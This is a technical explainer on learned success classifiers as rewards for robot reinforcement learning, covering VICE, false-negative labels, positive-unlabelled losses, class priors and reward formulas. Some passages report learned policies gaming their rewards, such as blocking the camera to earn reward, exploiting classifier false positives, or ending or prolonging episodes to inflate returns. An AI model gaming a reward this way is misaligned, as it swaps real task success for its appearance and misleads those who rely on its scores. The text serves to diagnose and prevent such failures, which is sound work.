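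Because its scores fall, VICE's classifier also can't be used to test for success. In the example, D at the goal is 0.99 at the start and 0.5 once the visits match. LAMP's rule, which declares success above 0.90, would accept the first successes and reject the later ones. Anyone who uses VICE needs a separate way to measure how often the robot succeeds.

### VICE's own discriminator

The classifier that Fu and colleagues designed takes a slightly different form. It judges a state s together with the action a that the robot took there:

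D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability, or for continuous movements the probability density, with which the current policy chooses action a in state s. The policy network computes this number anyway, so the classifier only has to learn f. The odds are exp f(s, a)/π(a|s), and the log-odds are

f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

When the classifier can no longer distinguish the success examples from the policy's samples, D is one half and the log-odds are zero. But f then equals log π(a|s), which can still vary. If the policy gives one action probability 0.8 and another 0.05, their values of f are −0.2 and −3.0. So f can still rank actions when their log-odds are all zero.

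In theory, f converges to the log probability that the task is done, given the state and action. This argument is only approximate because it assumes the policy's states are spread evenly over all possible states, whereas the negatives come from the states the policy visits. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this makes the negatives biased.

The derivation above can be used to estimate what the bias does. Suppose the actions paired with the success images come from the current policy, as they do in the 2019 version of VICE. The actions then carry no information about which set a sample belongs to, so the best possible log-odds are again log[p₊(s)/ρ(s)]. This means that

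f(s, a) = log [p₊(s) / ρ(s)] + log π(a|s)

The function f still contains the ratio from the three-state example, and states that the policy visits too often still lose reward. Singh and colleagues also use a learning algorithm that maximises the reward minus log π(a|s), which encourages varied behaviour. When f is the reward, the policy maximises f − log π(a|s), which is the log-odds again. The discriminator's form keeps f from going flat, but under these conditions the log-odds can still go flat.

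### The link to generative networks and imitation

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network called the generator produces artificial images, and another called the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to make its images harder to detect. Luo and colleagues, whose SERL software includes VICE, compare the policy to the generator and the success classifier to the discriminator. The success images correspond to the real images.

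Raising the score is harder for a robot than for a GAN's generator. The generator can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the discriminator's score, because every step from generator to score is a known mathematical function. A robot's camera image depends on what the gripper, the mug and the table do, so the policy has to find out by trial and error which actions raise the score.

GANs are also notoriously unstable, and so is VICE. In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) name instability and mode collapse as common problems of such methods. Mode collapse means the generator produces only one kind of output, as when a policy puts every book in the left slot. They found *mixup* and a *gradient penalty* essential for stabilising VICE on images. Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and the gradient penalty discourages the classifier's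 output from changing too sharply when the image changes slightly.

*Adversarial imitation learning* also trains a policy against a discriminator, which compares the policy's states and actions with those in an expert's demonstrations. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* treats VICE as one of these methods, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with success examples in place of full demonstrations.

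Matching only the outcomes can be useful even when demonstrations are available. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) gave VICE only the last few states of each demonstration as success examples. It argues that the actions a person takes while steering a robot by remote control differ from the best actions for a neural network. VICE lets the policy choose its own actions as long as they lead to similar states.

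### What success images cannot settle

The ratio p₊(s)/ρ(s) compares a person's images with a robot's visits. A designer would rather know how likely each state is to count as a success. According to *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, success images alone can't determine this. Its equation, an application of Bayes' rule, is

p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) × p_U(success) / p_U(s)

where U stands for the user who provided the images. The term p_U(s | success) is the share of the user's successes that look like s, which the images show. The term p_U(s) is how often the user was in state s at all, successfully or not, and the success images contain no record of that. If a person completes a task in two ways, the images show how often each way succeeded but not how often it was tried.

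The paper's example is a robot that puts objects away on shelves. A person usually uses a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly uses the shelves near the ground. Suppose 90% of the success images show the high shelf and 10% the low one. If the person also spent 90% of their time at the high shelf, the two shelves are equally good. But if the robot's own visits, 10% high and 90% low, replace the missing p_U(s), the ratio is 9 for the high shelf and 0.11 for the low one, which gives log-odds rewards of +2.2 and −2.2. The robot will then strain to reach the high shelf, even though the low one is just as acceptable and much easier to reach.

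VICE uses the learner's own rollouts as negatives. Its ratio is proportional to the true probability of success only if the states the person visits have the same distribution as the negatives. Fu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both assumed this without stating it. In VICE the assumption could hold only briefly at best, because each update changes the distribution of states the policy visits but not the person's.

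An alternative is to plan for the least favourable p_U(s). This amounts to giving less weight to success examples that the policy already visits often, so the policy tries to reach many of them, not only the easiest. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* tested its method on a navigation task with two groups of success examples. The policy went straight to the nearer group when it learned from data spread evenly over the area, but it learned to visit both when new data was continually collected with the current policy.

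VICE's ratio should have a similar effect, because the reward falls at successes that the policy reaches often. This is useful if the designer wants a variety of outcomes and a nuisance otherwise. The proportions of the success images matter as well as their variety. A person who takes 70 photographs of the high shelf and ten of the low shelf is also specifying, perhaps unintentionally, how often the policy should use each shelf.

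### The 2018 tests

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In the maze task, a point has to reach a goal, and the policy receives 64 × 64 pixel images of the maze from above. In the ant task, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, using its joint angles and position instead of images. In the pusher task, an arm has to push a cylinder to a goal, using images and joint readings.

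They compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true binary reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal (lower is better) over five trials, for the version of each method whose objective is success at every time step.

| Task | Success states provided | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
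| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant result is the most striking. The robot started 3 metres from the goal and ended, on average, 2.71 metres from it with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres from it with VICE. The pusher result is also clear, because it varied little between trials. The maze result is weaker because the difference between VICE and the fixed classifier, 0.15, is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.19 and 0.29.

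VICE also did better than the true reward on the ant and pusher tasks, even though the true reward is never wrong. Unlike the true reward, which is binary, VICE's reward changes on the way to the goal as states become more or less typical of the success examples. On the pusher task, VICE performed about as well as a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder.

The fixed classifier that Fu and colleagues compared with VICE was trained on negatives from a random policy, in equal number to the positives. A random policy on the ant task probably stays near the starting point, so the classifier would see few failures from the space between the start and the goal. A HIL-SERL operator, by contrast, deliberately records near-misses. The tests show that a policy's own states make better negatives than random ones, but Fu and colleagues did not compare VICE with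 a classifier trained on carefully labelled failures.

VICE did less well in later tests. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* compared several methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 success examples. VICE made no progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail, both of which the paper's own method learned. A related off-policy method that included a gradient penalty also failed on those two tasks, so the lack of a gradient penalty does not seem to fully explain VICE's failures.

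### Making VICE practical on a real arm

The original VICE used an on-policy learning algorithm, which discards its data after each update. On the ant and pusher tasks it trained for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million steps. Singh and colleagues' real arm took about 90 minutes to make 6,200 steps on the mug task. At that pace, 10 million steps would take about 100 days of continuous practice.

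In 2019, Singh and colleagues therefore combined VICE with the off-policy soft actor-critic and drew the classifier's negatives from the replay buffer. The theory requires negatives from the current policy, but the buffer also contains states from many earlier ones. The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each old sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. They left the weights out, citing earlier work on adversarial imitation in which omitting them caused no problems in theory or in practice.

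Keeping old negatives makes the correction to the reward weaker at first but longer lasting. In the three-state example, suppose half of the buffer comes from the starting policy and half from the policy that moved to B. The combined visits are 0.50 at A, 0.49 at B and 0.01 at C, and the rewards are −3.9, −1.7 and +4.5. The reward at B has fallen less than it would with fresh samples alone. But if the policy leaves B, fresh samples soon contain few examples of it, and the reward there can recover. The buffer keeps the old examples, which makes it harder for the policy to return to a false positive it has already exploited.

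The delay grows as the buffer fills. After 6,000 steps, the latest 500 make up about 8% of the stored states. If the policy has just found a new false positive, most of the negatives in each training batch will come from earlier, less relevant behaviour.

VICE's discriminator also needs an action for each success example, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include one. Singh and colleagues let the current policy choose an action for each success image, so a person can specify a task with photographs alone. They argue that using the policy's actions doesn't change the result at convergence, because by then those actions match the expert's.

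Retraining the classifier would also make stored rewards out of date, because an image that earned a high reward before may earn a low one afterwards. The replay buffer in this version therefore stores only states and actions, and the current classifier computes the reward each time the learning algorithm draws a sample. The value estimates still take time to adjust, since they summarise rewards from an earlier classifier.

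Singh and colleagues tested this version on the real arm with 80 success images for each task and ten trials of each final policy. A fixed classifier failed on all three tasks. Off-policy VICE draped the cloth in every trial and shelved the book in 60% of them, but never got the mug onto the coaster. On a simulated mug task, all five of its training runs had succeeded with only ten success images. Policy negatives can therefore turn failure into success on a real robot, but they don't always. Adding a few dozen human labels during practice solved all three real tasks.

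### Later robots

Negatives from the policy need no human labels, so VICE suits robots that practise unattended. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a three-fingered hand to turn a valve and slide beads along a rod. A person provided success images at the start, and the robot then practised alone, without anyone resetting the valve or beads between attempts.

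With VICE alone and no resets, the hand spent much of its time close to the goal and got little experience of the rest of the task, so the policy failed from most starting positions. Zhu and colleagues added a second policy that took over at regular intervals and moved the hand into unfamiliar states, so that the main policy had to practise from new positions. With this addition, the hand learned to turn the valve in 17 hours and to move the beads in 5, and it succeeded from nearly all starting positions. Retraining the classifier could not have fixed the earlier failure, which came more from the narrow range of experience than from false positives.

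Hu and colleagues used VICE to teach a four-fingered hand to rotate objects into a chosen position, with 400 success images per task. They retrained the classifier after every attempt, on batches of 256 success images and 256 states from the replay buffer. To speed up learning, they also loaded the learning algorithm's buffer with experience from earlier tasks.

This raised a problem that a fixed classifier for a single task doesn't have. A classifier for rotating a toy football would give almost no reward to old recordings of a T-shaped pipe, making them nearly useless for learning. Hu and colleagues instead scored recordings of other objects with the classifiers from their original tasks and kept those rewards fixed. The changing classifier assigned rewards only to current experience and to old experience with the same object.

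With the extra experience, the hand reached 80% success on a three-pronged object in about 6 hours, compared with more than 10 hours from scratch. On the pipe it reached 60% in 6 hours instead of 13. The football was harder, and no method exceeded 30%. An attempt counted as a success if the object was within 5 degrees of the target angle, regardless of the classifier's score. Both sides of the comparison used VICE, so the speed-up is evidence for reusing data and doesn't show how much VICE contributed. The experiment does show that an adversarial reward can support many hours of practice on a real hand.

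Some systems from 2026, including EvoHIL, also learn a reward from the robot's own rollouts but don't treat every state as a failure. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents another, eVTA₀, a reward model that learns from a mix of successful and failed rollouts to predict the chance that an attempt will eventually succeed. The training target for a rollout's last frame comes from the outcome, and the targets for earlier frames come from the predictions of a slowly updated copy of the model.

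eVTA₀ differs most clearly from VICE when the robot gets the mug onto the coaster. eVTA₀ treats that rollout as an example of success, while VICE adds the same frames to its negatives.

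## When some of the negatives are really successes

VICE's negatives include every frame in which the robot has put the mug properly on its coaster. These mislabelled frames are rare early in training but become common as the robot improves.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, ran into the same problem with AGILE, a method that trains agents in a simulated grid world to follow written instructions. AGILE's classifier uses pictures of finished goal states as positives and the policy's own states as negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that as the policy improves, the successes mislabelled as negatives lower the classifier's accuracy, which makes the policy worse.

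### Why unlimited images would make the labels harmless

Let η (eta) be the share of rollout frames that show real successes, known as the *class prior*. Suppose these successes look just like the success images and no failure does. At a successful state, the density of the policy's visits is then η times the density of the success images, p₊. The formula for the best possible classifier gives

D = p₊ / (p₊ + η p₊) = 1 / (1 + η)

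At a failure, p₊ is zero, so the score is also zero.

| Share of successes among rollout frames (η) | Score of a real success | Best possible accuracy at telling the two sets apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The level of the scores changes, but successes still rank above failures, so a policy trained to maximize the score still moves toward the coaster. A threshold of 0.9 would reject real successes once η passed 0.11, while a threshold just below 0.5 would keep accepting them. All this assumes that failures never look like success images. The earlier example of a mug in front of the coaster violated that assumption, which is why its rewards eventually reversed.

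η is measured over frames, not attempts. If the robot gets the mug onto the coaster after 60 frames of every attempt and leaves it there for the remaining 40, η is 0.4. If each attempt ended at the first successful frame, η would be less than 0.02, even though every attempt succeeded.

### What goes wrong with a few dozen images

A real classifier might be trained on 80 success images and thousands of rollout frames. A large network can memorise so few positives, then score them near 1 and everything the robot does near 0, whether or not the mug is on the coaster. Training favours memorisation because it gives a lower loss. At η = 0.5, the average loss is near zero for a classifier that has memorised the images, compared with about 0.48 for the best classifier that judges only the task.

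The classifier can separate the two sets without memorising whole images. It can use a change of lighting between the photo session and the robot's practice, or a pen that happened to be on the table in only one of them. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why this problem gets worse during training. At first, the position of the mug separates the sets well. Once the robot can put the mug in the right place, its position no longer helps, so training pushes the classifier to rely on whatever differences remain.

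They tested this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. When they added two irrelevant blocks, ordinary adversarial imitation failed. The classifier had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. Its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, but it scored 25 held-out demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the robot. Learning improved greatly when the robot's attempts started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so the classifier could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart. This is strong evidence that the irrelevant blocks caused the failure.

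This kind of overfitting can happen even without false negative labels. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured the harm from the labels themselves in a simulated grid world, using the simulator's true reward to remove successful attempts from the negatives without showing that reward to the policy. On a task of walking to a named object, this raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% with about 2,000 demonstrations, but only from 98.7% to 99.7% with all 125,000. The false labels therefore did much more damage when positives were scarce. A grid world is much simpler than a camera view of a real table, but 80 photographs are also far fewer than 2,000 demonstrations.

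### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed to stop calling the rollouts failures. Their method, PURL, treats rollout frames as unlabelled examples, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown order. *Positive-unlabelled learning* is an established way to train a classifier on such data. It uses three average losses:

- R¹(P) is the loss on the success images when their label is "success".
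- R⁰(P) is the loss on the same images if their label were "failure".
- R⁰(U) is the loss on the rollout frames when their label is "failure".

If the true failures N were known, the classifier could minimise the ordinary loss, weighted by how common each class is:

η R¹(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N)

Nobody has marked the failures, but the rollouts are a mixture of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η. If the robot's successes look like the success images, then

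R⁰(U) = η R⁰(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N)

Solving this for (1 − η) R⁰(N) and substituting the result into the ordinary loss gives a loss that needs no labelled failures:

η R¹(P) + R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P)

The last term subtracts the part of R⁰(U) that wrongly penalises high scores on real successes. With unlimited data, the best classifier under this loss outputs the probability that a rollout frame is a success. Real successes would therefore score 1 at any η, instead of falling towards 0.5.

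For example, suppose η = 0.5 and the classifier gives the success images a score of about 0.9. Then R¹(P) is 0.1 and R⁰(P) is about 2.4. If R⁰(U) is 1.3, the total is 0.05 + 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.15. The corrected part, R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P), is 0.1, which is the estimated contribution of the failures.

Now suppose R⁰(U) falls to 0.9. The corrected part becomes 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, but a real average loss can't be negative. If the classifier scored the robot's successes as highly as the success images, those successes alone would add 1.2 to R⁰(U). Since the total is only 0.9, the classifier must be scoring them lower, so it has begun to tell the two sources apart. A flexible network can keep reducing its loss this way without getting any better at recognising success.

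Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, had already found a remedy, which Xu and Denil adopted. It stops the corrected part from counting as less than zero:

η R¹(P) + max(0, R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P))

In the example, the clip replaces −0.3 with 0, and the total is 0.05. Kiryo and colleagues go further during training. When the corrected part of a batch is negative, their algorithm takes a step to raise it, which undoes some of the overfitting. Because small batches are noisy, a tolerance, β, can allow slightly negative values. This general form is a safer starting point for implementing PURL, because the version Xu and Denil write out with logarithms appears to swap two of the averages.

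### The PURL experiments

Xu and Denil tested the corrected loss on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red block on a blue one. They ran each method five times, with 50 expert trajectories for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The classifiers received camera images, while the policies received exact positions, which made control easier.

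All the methods learned to walk. On lifting, ordinary adversarial imitation failed unless the classifier's images were heavily *augmented* (randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured during training). With the corrected loss and augmentation, the robot learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, the ordinary classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better but stayed below the best possible performance.

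The classifiers' scores during the lifting task help explain the difference. Both classifiers rejected held-out failures and kept recognising the demonstrations they had trained on. But the ordinary classifier gradually stopped recognising held-out demonstrations, while the corrected one still accepted all of them. The corrected classifier also accepted more rollout frames as the policy improved, ending near the assumed share of 0.5. That last result is weaker evidence, because the loss pushes the classifier towards accepting this share.

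Xu and Denil also applied the correction to classifier exploitation, the opposite problem. They trained a reward model on states with known rewards and then kept it fixed. In stacking, the policy learned to get reward by blocking the camera's view of all the objects. In lifting, the model kept giving high reward after the arm had dropped the banana, because the gripper was out of view. Both failures came from the plain reward model, which never used rollouts as negatives.

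To fix this, they added a second classifier that learned to recognise states similar to the reward model's training data, with rollouts as unlabelled examples. The reward counted only if this classifier scored the state above 0.5. The classifier withheld the reward when the gripper or the objects disappeared, and the lifting policies then did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. When they instead trained the second classifier with all rollouts as negatives, performance rose at first and then declined.

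These tests support the correction, but they used whole expert trajectories rather than success images. A trajectory includes frames from long before the task is finished, so a "positive" state was any state an expert might pass through. A set of success images covers only the end of the task and usually contains far fewer images than 50 trajectories.

### Choosing the class prior

The corrected loss needs a value for η, which is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge this but keep η fixed during each run. They searched for a good value for each task and settled on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking in the imitation tests. Such a search is easy in simulation, but on a real robot every value requires another training run and someone to count the successes.

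If η, the assumed fraction of successes among the rollouts, is too low, the classifier underrates real successes. With 0.5 assumed and 0.8 true, the best score for a success is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If η is too high, the classifier has to accept some failures as successes. With 0.5 assumed and 0.2 true, it can score the success images highly without triggering the clip only if it also accepts 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the failures. These are most likely to be near-misses, so a high η early in training could bring back the false positives that policy negatives were meant to remove. In the lifting experiment, the classifier labelled every trajectory a failure at low values of η and a success at high values.

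Kiryo and colleagues tested values of η up to 20% above or below the true value on four datasets of text, images and other data. Underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates, and a slight overestimate sometimes gave the best result. These results are reassuring only for small errors. If η stays fixed while a robot goes from almost no successes to mostly successes, it will be off by far more than 20% for much of training.

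A running estimate of η would be better. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) estimates a new class prior from the original positive and unlabelled data together with a new unlabelled set. In its example, the share of positives rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which could easily happen during robot training. Methods for this kind of shift usually assume that only the proportions change, and that successes and failures each look the same as before. But a learning robot's failures also change, from mugs at the far end of the table to mugs on the edge of the coaster. It would be simpler to have a person label 100 randomly chosen frames from the replay buffer, which would estimate η to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

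Newer methods still use the non-negative correction. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies it to learning from stored data with many possible goals. *CounterAlign* (2026) uses it to train robot policies that follow instructions, but adds a term that penalises extreme scores. With the correction alone, its classifier tends to overfit and saturate, giving useless rewards.

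### Removing the clues

Another approach is to remove the differences that reveal an image's source, most directly by collecting both sets of images under the same conditions. *PDM* (2026), an imitation method for legged robots, does this in simulation. Its classifier compares rollouts from two policies on the same simulated robot, rather than recorded reference motions with rollouts. For the mug, this means taking the success images with the robot's own camera, in its usual workspace, at different times of day and with the arm in view.

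Augmentation hides some of the remaining differences. Żołna, Reed and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, cropped and rotated them, and added noise. This raised the reward of one adversarial method from about 115 to 165 out of 200 on plain lifting, but only from 5 to 30 when the scene contained the two irrelevant blocks. Augmentation can stop the classifier from relying on lighting, but it can't hide object positions, because the classifier needs those to judge the task.

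Their own method, TRAIL, addresses this by adding a constraint. The first frames of an attempt show no progress on the task, so a classifier that can distinguish the first ten frames of a demonstration from the first ten of a rollout must be using irrelevant clues. Whenever it does so, TRAIL reverses the loss on those frames to make the classifier unlearn the difference. With augmentation, TRAIL scored about 180 on lifting with the irrelevant blocks. Isolated success images have no early frames, but a person could photograph unfinished scenes in the same session and compare them with unfinished scenes from the rollouts.

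General limits on the classifier help less. Żołna, Reed and colleagues got a slight improvement from spectral normalisation, which restricts how sharply a network's output can change, but the method still failed with the extra blocks. *TAD* (2026), which trains one robot policy to imitate another, uses *label smoothing*, with training targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. A classifier that separates the sources perfectly then gives log-odds of about +2.2 and −2.2, instead of increasingly extreme values. This keeps the reward within bounds, but a success that the classifier mistakes for a failure still gets about −2.2.

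### Keeping successes out of the negatives

Ending attempts early reduces the number of successes labelled as negatives. TRAIL stops an attempt when the classifier's score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. With this rule, the arm reached human-level performance on three simulated tasks, although stopping based on the true reward worked better. Early stopping solved the harder tasks with irrelevant blocks only when the constraint was added.

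AGILE keeps all the attempts but ranks the policy's states by their scores and drops the highest-scoring ones from the negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results by dropping the top 75%, which kept training stable and led to 99.5% success. When they dropped fewer states, the policy learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Of these experiments, this is the closest to learning from success images because AGILE uses isolated goal states. However, it needed more than 100,000 goal states to perform best, and reached only 60% with 8,000.

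Dropping the highest scores also removes useful negatives. A mug that sits in front of the coaster but scores 0.95 is the kind of negative VICE needs, and AGILE's rule would discard it along with the real successes. Only a reliable check of the outcome, usually by a person, can separate the two.

A robot that learns several tasks has another source of negatives. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues paired each of the agent's attempts with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An attempt that succeeded at "go to the yellow key" almost always fails at "go to the red ball", so it can usually serve as a negative for the second instruction. Combined with an extra classifier that recognised unfinished demonstrations, this method reached at least 96.5% success on three tasks with one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations. An attempt can still satisfy the wrong instruction by chance, so *CounterAlign* treats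 its relabelled examples as unlabelled rather than negative.

Removing successes can eventually leave too few negatives. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) follows robot policies and a success classifier through repeated rounds of retraining. In three cases, a round of data collection contained no failures, and the retrained classifier then accepted failures that the original classifier rejected. Keeping a permanent set of confirmed failures in the training data should make this less likely. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) deals with a similar shortage by adding noise to some of the policy's actions, so that its classifier continues to get examples of poor behaviour.

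The fixed classifiers of Johannsmeier and Narang avoid this problem because no rollout from training becomes a negative. But a fixed classifier keeps its original errors. In one round described in *Keep or Roll Back?*, the classifier accepted 65 of a new policy's 196 failures, though the object never reached the goal in any of them. The original classifier had also scored the two failures the paper examines at 0.96 and 0.95, so retraining had not caused the error.

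### A comparison on stored data

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) compares several of these remedies under the same conditions. Its method, ORIL, learns entirely from stored robot data. It trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from unlabelled attempts, uses the classifier to assign a reward to every stored frame, and then trains a policy with those rewards. Because the data set never changes, η stays constant, which removes one objection to using a fixed value.

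Each of the four simulated arm tasks had 8,000 stored attempts, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The rest included many unmarked successes. The table gives the average reward over three training runs on two of the tasks, out of a maximum of 400.

| Source of the reward | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | 214 | 257 |
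| Classifier with TRAIL's constraint | 224 | 178 |
| Classifier with general regularisation only | 173 | 232 |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |

The method in the last row imitates a classifier that has completely memorised its positives. It did worst on sliding but was still useful for stacking, so how much memorising hurts depends on the task. The positive-unlabelled classifier beat general regularisation (augmentation, plus training the classifier on only half of the unlabelled data) on both tasks. TRAIL's constraint did about as well on sliding but much worse on stacking.

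ORIL used η = 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the stored attempts were successful. This mismatch may matter less than it seems, because ORIL's positives included every frame of a demonstration, and the early frames of failed attempts can look much like those of demonstrations. ORIL also left out the non-negative clip, so these results don't show whether the clip would have helped.

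### Recognising the fault during training

The clearest sign that the classifier has memorised its positives is a gap between its scores for the training images and for held-out success images. Even an ideal classifier's score for a success drops from 1 towards 0.5 as the policy improves, so a falling score alone is not enough. In the ideal case, though, the scores for both sets fall together. If the training images still score 0.98 while the held-out images have dropped to 0.2, the classifier has probably memorised the training images. The held-out images should come from a separate session.

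Very high accuracy is another warning sign. With equal numbers of success images and rollout frames, a classifier that judges only the task can reach an accuracy of at most 1 − η/2. If a person estimates that half of the recent frames show successes, that limit is about 75%, so a classifier that still separates the sets with 99% accuracy must be using something other than task success. High accuracy is less informative at the start of training, when almost all the negatives are real failures. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that it can still be a problem then, because an overconfident classifier may give the policy no useful reward.

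An engineer can check what the classifier is using by showing it unfinished scenes from both the photo session and the rollouts. If it consistently scores the photo-session scenes higher, it is probably responding to the lighting, the background or some other difference between the sessions. If the corrected part of the positive-unlabelled loss keeps going negative, that also suggests that the classifier is separating the images by source, or that the assumed η is too high.

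When successful rollouts are labelled as negatives, the robot's success rate usually rises and then falls while the classifier's loss keeps improving. Watching a few of the latest attempts helps to distinguish this problem from classifier exploitation. If the reward is high when the mug is beside the coaster, the classifier has a false positive. If the mug is on the coaster but the reward is as low as for a failure, false negative labels are the more likely cause.

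## Turning the classifier's output into a reward

A success classifier gives each image a probability p of showing success, and the designer needs a formula that turns p into a reward. Two formulas that rank single images in the same order can still lead to very different behaviour, because a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the rewards over a whole attempt, which may last a hundred steps.

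### Five formulas for the same image

The simplest formula gives a reward of 1 when p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Other choices are p itself, its logarithm, and the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Adversarial imitation methods often use −log(1 − p). The table shows the reward from each formula, using natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.85.

| p | Threshold | p | log p | −log(1 − p) | Log-odds |
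|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.30 | +2.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 | +4.60 |

With a threshold, small errors in p rarely change the reward, but the robot gets no guidance until it first succeeds. Current systems that use thresholds therefore also rely on demonstrations.

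The logarithm stretches differences between low scores. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to log p, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Singh and colleagues chose log p partly because it often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. However, log p has no lower limit. If the arm blocks the camera and one frame scores one in a million, that frame lowers the total reward by 13.8, as much as 20 frames at 0.5. Setting a floor on log p, such as −5, limits this penalty.

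The log-odds have no upper limit either, which makes overconfident false positives more attractive to the policy. A failure that looks like success and scores 0.999 gets a reward of 6.9, while a real success that scores 0.95 gets only 2.9. With log p, the rewards are −0.001 and −0.05, so the policy gains almost nothing by preferring the look-alike.

### Why the sign matters

Suppose an attempt lasts at most 100 steps and ends early if the mug reaches the coaster or falls off the table. The mug is now near the coaster, where the classifier gives it 0.5. The robot could push it for ten more steps and finish, with a score of 0.99 on the last frame. It could also hover, leaving the mug where it is until time runs out, or knock it off the table at once, with a score of 0.01 for a single frame. The total rewards, without discounting, are:

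| Reward | Finish | Hover | Knock off | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| p | 6.0 | 50 | 0.01 | Hover |
| log p | −6.9 | −69 | −4.6 | Knock off |
| −log(1 − p) | 11.5 | 69 | 0.01 | Hover |
| Log-odds | +4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | Finish |

A discount factor of 0.99 doesn't change which behaviour has the highest total in any row.

The reward log p is never positive, and ten steps at p = 0.5 add up to −6.9. After an attempt ends, the algorithm counts the missing steps as zero, the same reward log p would give if the mug were certain to be on the coaster. An attempt that fails quickly can therefore score higher than one that succeeds slowly. If rewards are always positive instead, the robot does better by lingering near the goal, because finishing ends the attempt and stops the rewards.

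Log-odds rewards can still favour failure, even though they can be positive or negative. If the classifier scored the ten steps before success at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the total reward for finishing would be −17.4, and knocking the mug off the table would again give a higher total.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues analysed this bias in adversarial imitation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2 and back, then to state 2 again and on to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives 0.5 to the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 to the step into the goal and 0 to the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D), natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The detour earns about 2.44, even though the step back earns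 nothing, because the policy collects the reward for the step from state 1 to state 2 twice.

They also explain that the log-odds cause trouble early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy's behaviour. Most rewards are then negative, so policies commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### Giving the end of an attempt its own reward

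Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for what happens after an attempt ends. They treat a finished attempt as entering an extra *absorbing state*, which lasts forever. Most methods implicitly give this state a reward of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add it, marked with a flag, to both the demonstrations and the rollouts, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert ends its attempts.

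If the learned reward of the absorbing state is r, ending an attempt adds γr/(1 − γ) to its value. With γ = 0.99 this is 99r, so even a reward of −0.05 lowers the value by about 5. Calculating this amount directly was much less stable than letting the learning algorithm estimate it step by step.

They tested the remedy on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly when they added the absorbing state.

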